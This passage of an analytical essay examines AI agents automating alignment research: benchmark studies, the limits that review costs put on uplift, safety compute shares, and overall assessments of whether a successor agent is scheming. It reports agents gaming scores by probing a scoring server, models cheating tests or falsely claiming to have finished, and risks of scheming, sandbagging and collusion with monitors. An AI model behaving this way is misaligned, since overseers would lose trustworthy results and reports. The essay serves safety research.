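The methods had mixed results on other tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, changing only the settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The code result was about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

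Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and it improved the score by half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the original gap, not 97%. They suspect they adapted it poorly. One failed attempt is little reason to think the other methods would fail at that scale, but there is no evidence yet that any of them would work.

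The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of this, and they disqualified the entries they caught. They found that limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

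### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents problems closer to everyday alignment work. They chose ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception, and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each method could run for about 30 minutes on one processor.

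Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The agents' score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that they closed on each benchmark. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on all of them.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports the best score for each failure. Agents closed 96% of the distance for reward hacking (gaming a measure instead of doing what the user wants), 82% for deception, 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. So even among failures that people know how to measure, agents fixed some much more completely than others.

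The improvements carried over to several new settings. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations where another AI system invented new situations to provoke the failure, the trained models nearly always did better than the untrained ones. But some of these tests were closer to the original task than others. For power seeking, the unseen benchmark was a new set of games from a collection the agents had already optimised against.

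The methods may also have harmed the models in a way that the study was too small to detect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A method would have been rejected only if the drop was more than about 11 to 13 points.

### Why it isn't a direct comparison with people

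Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed or revise them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to general abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem with a small change.

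The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods are equally good and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high. This inflation probably can't explain all of the agents' advantage, but it could matter where the gap was small.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The scores were similar. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

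Human ideas may still help the agents, because every run began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once. But one more human idea probably adds little for an agent that has already read the literature.

In April, by contrast, giving nine agents different starting points had helped a lot. These were vague hints meant to stop the agents from all trying the same thing, and the agents used an older model. The two results are compatible if people mainly help by making the search more varied, and if newer agents with a good survey need less of that help.

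Chen and colleagues regard their study as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the methods the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, so five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours at $150 an hour. At that price, the search can be worthwhile even if the agents' ideas are no better than people's.

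They also had one model align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to how a company might use automated researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising against. The result is promising for those ten failures, but doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

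### What people did before the agents started

In both studies, people had already done the tasks in the table that are hardest to check. They chose the problem, decided what the score should measure, and tried to remove ways of cheating. Anthropic says it picked weak-to-strong supervision partly because the problem has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

For the August study, people inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. They also chose models whose scores left substantial room to improve but weren't already close to zero. These choices were sensible for an experiment, but they make the results better evidence about problems where progress is possible and easy to measure than about alignment research in general.

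Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor to measure in earlier models. Without a benchmark, agents have no score to guide their search for a fix. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on something for days. If each of 150 methods needed a three-day test, five agents working in parallel would take 90 days instead of two.

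*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) similarly describes research agents in general as more like "engineering optimizers" than fully autonomous researchers. They can find practical directions within a well-defined project and make them work.

According to Wen and colleagues, the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without exploiting flaws. Designing these evaluations could also be automated, but probably not as easily as the earlier work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked at how people direct agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play "a pivotal role", especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents weren't good enough at locating hacks, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to build tests that other systems can't cheat.

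### Specifying a failure and testing for it

One argument holds that this division of work between AI and people is likely to last. Testing for misalignment means comparing a model's behaviour with a standard, but whoever specifies misalignment has to create that standard and has nothing to compare it with. If this is right, companies can automate testing fairly easily but will still need people to decide what the tests should look for.

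If a user asks an agent to repair a program and the agent deletes a test that keeps failing, it might be cheating, or the test might have been out of date. A company could adopt a rule that agents must ask before deleting tests, and an AI system could then check thousands of records for violations. But the records can't show whether the rule is right, because when a well-behaved agent breaks it, the rule may be at fault.

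Both parts of the argument have good replies. AI can help with specification even if people make the final decision. It can search for cases where two rules conflict, suggest several definitions and show how each would classify real examples. People may find it much easier to choose among those definitions than to think of every difficult case themselves. In the agent example, an AI system could find 50 deleted tests that users were happy to lose, and the company could then change its rule.

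Testing is also harder to automate than the argument suggests, because it involves many small decisions about specification. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of AI systems that attack other models to find failures. Such a system has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to create, and how to interpret what the model does.

Automated tests can also miss serious problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in one version of a model. That version had a strong tendency to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This single case doesn't show how often the evaluations fail, but it does show that a good result on an automated test isn't enough to establish that a model is safe.

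The distinction is still useful because mistakes in specification spread further. Repeating a test run may reveal a bug in it, but if the definition of deception leaves out misleading statements that are literally true, every method that agents optimise against that definition can inherit the gap. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design their own alignment measures, and think those measures would be more likely than human ones to contain flaws that are hard to spot.

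### Can checkable work help with the rest?

The 2026 studies support part of the first step in Carlsmith's argument by showing that agents can do good alignment research when there is a score to improve. But his argument also requires them to do normal science, which includes choosing informative experiments and interpreting surprising results. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents were bad at both, though the questions came from outside alignment research.

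His second step, running many experiments on evaluation methods, seems realistic. Weak-to-strong supervision is a problem of this kind. Anthropic chose it partly because a method that worked across many domains might help train agents for fuzzier tasks, such as deciding the scope of a research project.

The third step is the most doubtful. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if nobody can evaluate the task that matters, there is no direct way to measure whether success on an easier task has carried over to it. In the April experiment, for example, some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on harder problems of the same type, so testing them on unfamiliar problems didn't reveal the exploitation.

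Picking the most common answer might keep working as mathematics problems get harder, but in a philosophical debate the most common answer could be a mistake that everyone shares. Researchers caught the shortcuts in April because they could inspect the methods and knew the correct answers, but they wouldn't know the correct answers in conceptual research.

Training agents to satisfy human reviewers could make this worse. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers can find 80. If training removes those 80, the reports will be much better, but reviewers will find none of the 20 remaining mistakes and may start to trust the agent more than they should.

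AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Carlsmith has several replies to this kind of objection. He wants AI systems that match top human experts, not superhuman ones whose work no expert could follow. Besides reading a piece of research, people can judge it by studying how the system that produced it behaves in many other situations, and perhaps by examining the system's internal reasoning for signs that it's trying to mislead them. He is also cautiously optimistic that building such a system won't require major conceptual advances, so people may be able to do the necessary conceptual work themselves.

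Both sides also recommend similar experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and research projects completed too recently for a model to have seen the results. These resemble Carlsmith's string theory example. If non-experts using a method consistently reached the right answer in many fields, it would be reasonable to trust the method more in a new field.

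How well results from the fields already tested apply to a new field depends on how similar the fields are. Experts can check the mathematics in string theory, but arguments about how a future AI system might behave often contain no mathematics to check. Someone has to judge whether that difference matters, which is also a conceptual question. Automating experimental work could make that judgement much better informed, but I don't think it can remove the need for it.

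The order in which AI learns these tasks also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that training on problems with verifiable answers may make AI better at capabilities research than at alignment research. Even if Carlsmith's third step would work eventually, AI companies could have much more capable systems before they finish the experiments it depends on.

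## Planning alignment work by task instead of by a single milestone

A company that wants AI to do alignment research can try to build a human-level alignment researcher and give that system the whole problem. It can instead delegate each task once AI does the task well enough and people can check the output, then move its researchers to the remaining tasks.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticises the simplest plan for a human-level researcher, in which a company builds one and asks it to "solve alignment". The company would need good reasons to trust the system before giving it that much influence. The instruction is also too vague to be useful. Unless people had worked out beforehand how to judge a plan, they might not be able to tell whether the system's was any good.

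Carlsmith's version of the milestone avoids some of this, because people can keep checking the work of a system that matches top experts. But the company still has to decide what to do before reaching the milestone, and AI becomes useful for different alignment tasks at different times. The essay predicts that AI will do much of the technical work on tests and monitoring before it can help much with threat modelling (working out how an AI system might cause harm). If a company waits for the milestone, it loses the research that AI could have done in the meantime, and its next model will be less safe than it could have been.

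The order of the work can matter too. A model that recognises when researchers are testing it might behave well only during tests, so researchers need a way to measure that ability before they rely on their alignment tests.

Delegating alignment research task by task depends on three premises:

1. Tasks can be separated, so AI can do some of them without doing the rest.
2. People can check the outputs one by one.
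3. Outputs that pass their checks add up to a trustworthy whole.

In the sycophancy project, for example, agents could search for a training method while people define sycophancy and approve the test. If the test, the method and the analysis each pass review, the company should be able to trust the conclusion that its model no longer flatters users.

### What checking costs

The ceiling on uplift from Amdahl's law leaves out the time people need to check what AI produces. If AI does a task share $s$ instantly, and checking its output takes a fraction $c$ of the time people used to spend on that work, the ceiling becomes

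$$U_{\max}=\frac{1}{(1-s)+s\,c}$$

Suppose AI takes over 32 hours of a 40-hour week, so $s$ is 0.8. Without review, people do only the other 8 hours of work, and research goes five times as fast. If review takes a quarter of the original 32 hours, it adds 8 hours, and research goes only 2.5 times as fast.

| Review time as a fraction of the original time (c) | Ceiling on uplift when s = 0.8 |
|---|---|
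| 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |

Review limits uplift even if AI does everything else. With $s$ at 1, the ceiling is $1/c$, so research can't become more than four times as fast if checking takes a quarter of the original time. Faster checking can raise the ceiling more than further automation does. When the ceiling is 2.5, halving the review time raises it to 3.3, while halving the share of work that people still do themselves raises it only to 3.1.

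Rejected work increases $c$. If only half of the outputs pass and each new attempt needs a full review, $c$ doubles. With $s$ at 0.8 and $c$ starting at 0.1, this doubling lowers the ceiling from 3.6 to 2.8.

A company could save time by checking only a sample of its agents' results. Suppose 20 of 1,000 results are wrong and reviewers check 5% of the 1,000. On average, they will find one mistake and miss 19. Checking a sample may be fine for roughly estimating how often the agents make mistakes, but not if any one mistake could make a dangerous model look safe.

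Review time can also fall because people check less carefully. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had increased while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They think the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too advanced for experts to understand. One OpenAI researcher they quote says he barely looks at raw code anymore. If $c$ falls from 0.25 to 0.1 because reviewers are less careful, the formula gives the same rise in uplift as if they had better tools.

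People may also get worse at checking work they no longer do. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not save a significant amount of time on average.

As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, which might include hundreds of agent runs, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop developing that work until they could. The audits wouldn't take much of researchers' time because auditors would choose only some of the work.

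Such audits would show whether people understand the research, but not whether it's right. They also wouldn't require people to explain a model's behavior any better than the rest of the field can. Auditors can reasonably set that limit, but it leaves out the question alignment researchers most need to answer, which is why models behave as they do.

### Why capabilities research might speed up more

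The same formula can show how AI might speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. The inputs in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them:

| Field | AI's task share (s) | Review cost (c) | Ceiling on uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 0.9 | 0.05 | 6.9 |
| Alignment research | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.8 |

There are two reasons to expect a gap in this direction. Bowkis and colleagues argue that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve directly, while alignment researchers can't. Mistakes in capabilities research also tend to be easier to recover from. For example, a company that chooses a bad architecture loses time and money but can then try another.

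Suppose that, without AI, it would take five years to build a dangerously capable system and five years to learn how to align it. With the uplifts in the table, building the system would take about 9 months and learning how to align it about 33 months. AI would speed up both fields but open a two-year gap between them.

Automating more alignment tasks wouldn't be enough to reverse the order, because with $c$ at 0.25 the uplift can't exceed 4. Checking would also have to take less time. If AI did 95% of alignment research and review took 5% of the original time, the ceiling would be about 10. The order could also reverse if capabilities research needed more review, perhaps because companies had to check AI-written code for deliberate sabotage. In this example, that review would have to take more than half of the original time.

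A shortage of experimental compute would narrow the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{compute}^{0.45}$$

If compute stayed fixed, raising labour 6.9-fold would make capabilities progress only 2.9 times as fast. Alignment research would still lag, progressing 1.8 times as fast, even if it needed no compute. But it could catch up with much smaller improvements than before. For example, with $s$ at 0.8 and $c$ at 0.1, it would progress 3.6 times as fast.

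Compute probably won't stay fixed unless something forces it to, because companies have more reason to buy compute when their researchers can do more with it. Tadepalli argues that this has already happened at Anthropic. METR attributed 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI, but he puts AI's share below 50% after accounting for the increase in research compute. He considers this an argument for regulations that limit research compute.

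### Safety's share of compute

A company can also make up for a lower uplift by giving alignment research more people and compute. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For the part of the research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) explains that safety work here includes alignment, interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations.

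Anthropic considers both figures conservative. *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* (The Indian Express) reports that compute that served safety and capabilities equally was counted as capabilities work. Safety research also usually needs less compute than training the largest models, and some of it depends more on human expertise. For example, a team of philosophers could do valuable alignment research for a year with almost no compute.

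The 12% shows that Anthropic's AI-driven research isn't only about capabilities, but it doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers delegate more than their colleagues do. The 6% may be lower only because it includes large experiments run by people, which safety research may need less often. Two percentages from one week also can't show whether safety's share is growing. Anthropic expects its measurements to change if companies agree to slow frontier development.

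The share also depends on how a company classifies its work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for use in laws or voluntary agreements that limit compute for capabilities research. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as safety. That makes sense for enforcing a limit, but a company that adopted a stricter definition could report a lower safety share without changing any of its research.

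### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a hypothetical company that automates alignment research step by step, using a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. People and the current agent study how to align the next one. They combine all their research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which helps assess its successor.

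The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. If a company assessed many agents and gave each a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of them should be scheming. Since each new agent will do research, the company also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to make the next assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a company whose agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, but which still ends up with convincing evidence that a dangerous agent is safe. They set aside the possibilities that a scheming agent sabotages the research, or that people and agents together fail to find a way to align the next agent.

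This could happen because some of the work behind the assessment is very hard to check. Deploying the agent to see how it behaves would be too dangerous, so researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, or other models deliberately given a flaw. Someone then has to judge how well a good result on a proxy predicts what the agent would do in the real world. Someone also has to decide which lines of research deserve more resources and whether the research as a whole has missed anything important.

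Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make mistakes in these judgements too, but think mistakes in research done by AI agents would be harder to catch. The agents could learn to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice, and could produce so much research that reviewers have to rush. The agents might also eventually base their arguments on concepts that people can't follow.

Current models already misreport their work in some situations. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates probably overstate how often agents misreport ordinary research, where an honest solution usually exists. Many such errors are still fairly easy for reviewers to catch, but they may become harder to catch as agents take on work without a clear test.

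### Ten papers that share an assumption

A company can combine results incorrectly even if each one is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave.

For example, suppose each of ten papers describes a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent has a 40% chance of passing. Before the tests, the company thinks its agent is as likely to be scheming as not. The agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent had a $0.4^{10}$ chance of doing that, so the chance that this agent is scheming is now about 1 in 9,500.

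But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes every test. If the theory is right, a scheming agent passes each test a third of the time. The 40% in each paper is still correct, because $0.1+0.9\times\frac{1}{3}=0.4$. But a scheming agent now has about a 10% chance of passing all ten tests, almost entirely because the theory might be wrong. The chance that this agent is scheming is therefore

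$$\frac{0.1}{1+0.1}\approx 9\%$$

Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change this figure.

Finding such shared assumptions could take far more work as research accumulates. Ten papers can be paired in 45 ways, and 100 papers in 4,950. Comparing pairs may not be enough, since a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. The formula for review work assumes that $c$ stays the same as AI produces more research, but checking how the results fit together could make $c$ rise.

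Papers can also become linked suddenly. If an agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same time.

Existing methods for supervising AI don't solve this problem. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until people have to judge only one disputed step. Debate can work when the claim follows from a chain of deductions, but an overall safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways.

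### Which premise fails

The argument most weakens the premise that a body of work can be trusted if each output has been checked. All ten papers in the example could pass a careful review, and the company would still underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 800.

It also shows that people can check only some outputs one by one. A reviewer can repeat an experiment to see whether the result was real, but can't confirm in the same way that the result applies to a more capable agent. The premise that tasks can be separated is more accurate, although small choices in one task, such as which behaviours to test for, affect what the company can conclude later.

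These problems don't justify waiting for a human-level alignment researcher. A company that waited would still need an overall safety assessment before it could trust the system, and it would have less experience checking research done by AI. It would be more sensible to delegate tasks whose outputs people can check and keep people responsible for the assessment. That would give up some of the uplift, because the assessment would become a bottleneck task. It also wouldn't guarantee a good assessment, because people can overlook shared assumptions too.

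### How much imperfect evidence is worth

Evidence can be useful even when its errors are related. The ten tests in the example lowered the estimated chance of scheming from 50% to 9%, which is a large improvement if the company would otherwise have deployed the agent without testing it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has some of the same problems, so relying on people alone wouldn't avoid them.

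However, this reply works only if the company believes the 9% figure. A company that would have refused to deploy an agent with a 50% chance of scheming might deploy it after calculating a risk of 1 in 9,500. In that case, the tests would have made things worse. Companies under pressure to release a model will also have more reason to look for mistakes in alarming estimates than in reassuring ones.

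More varied evidence would help. A company could have people or models from another developer test the agent using a different theory. If that test were independent of the others and a scheming agent had a 40% chance of passing it, a pass would lower the risk from 9% to about 4%. But models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may share more blind spots than it seems.

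Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, chosen so that another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could check these few results far more easily than thousands of papers. But if the original papers all share a false assumption, the new results could share it too, even if they predict the papers' conclusions perfectly.

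### Delegating early to learn where it fails

Companies could learn which checks fail by delegating some alignment tasks now, while AI's mistakes are still relatively easy to find. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* recommends starting with procedures that people have already designed, such as generating tests, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and monitoring its behaviour. Its author was much more sceptical that AI at the time could devise and carry out new research.

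A company can prepare these procedures before it has the model that will run them. For instance, to use a new model as a monitor, the company needs tests for whether the model is deliberately underperforming, would collude with the models it monitors, or is badly misaligned in other ways. If those tests already exist, the company can start using the model soon after training it.

Researchers can also prepare clear project descriptions and several measures of success that are hard to game. Once carrying out a project takes little effort, a good description of what to do becomes more valuable. Some other preparations, such as improving physical security or changing how an organisation works, will take months or years however capable AI becomes.

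A company could test how well its checks work by following another proposal by Bowkis and colleagues. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI's help. If the second team finds 18 of 20, its method catches about 90% of errors like those. That would be much better evidence than an impression that the papers look sound.

But the test provides little information about errors that nobody thought to plant. It may also become less informative as models improve. Current models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that methods that work on them may not work on models that exceed human abilities. Early delegation can therefore show that a check is inadequate, but success on current models is only weak evidence that the check will keep working.

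Researchers who delegate a task early may also lose the skill to check the AI's work on it, as the experiments with developers suggest. A company could limit this loss by having people do some of the work themselves, although that would reduce the uplift.

Finding faults is one of the safer tasks to delegate to AI. If an AI system points out a flaw in a safety argument, people can often confirm it themselves without knowing why the system looked there or whether it shares assumptions with other systems. If the system finds nothing wrong, however, they can't easily tell whether the argument is sound or the system missed something. A company therefore needs much less trust in AI to use it to find reasons not to deploy a model than to accept its assurance that the model is safe.
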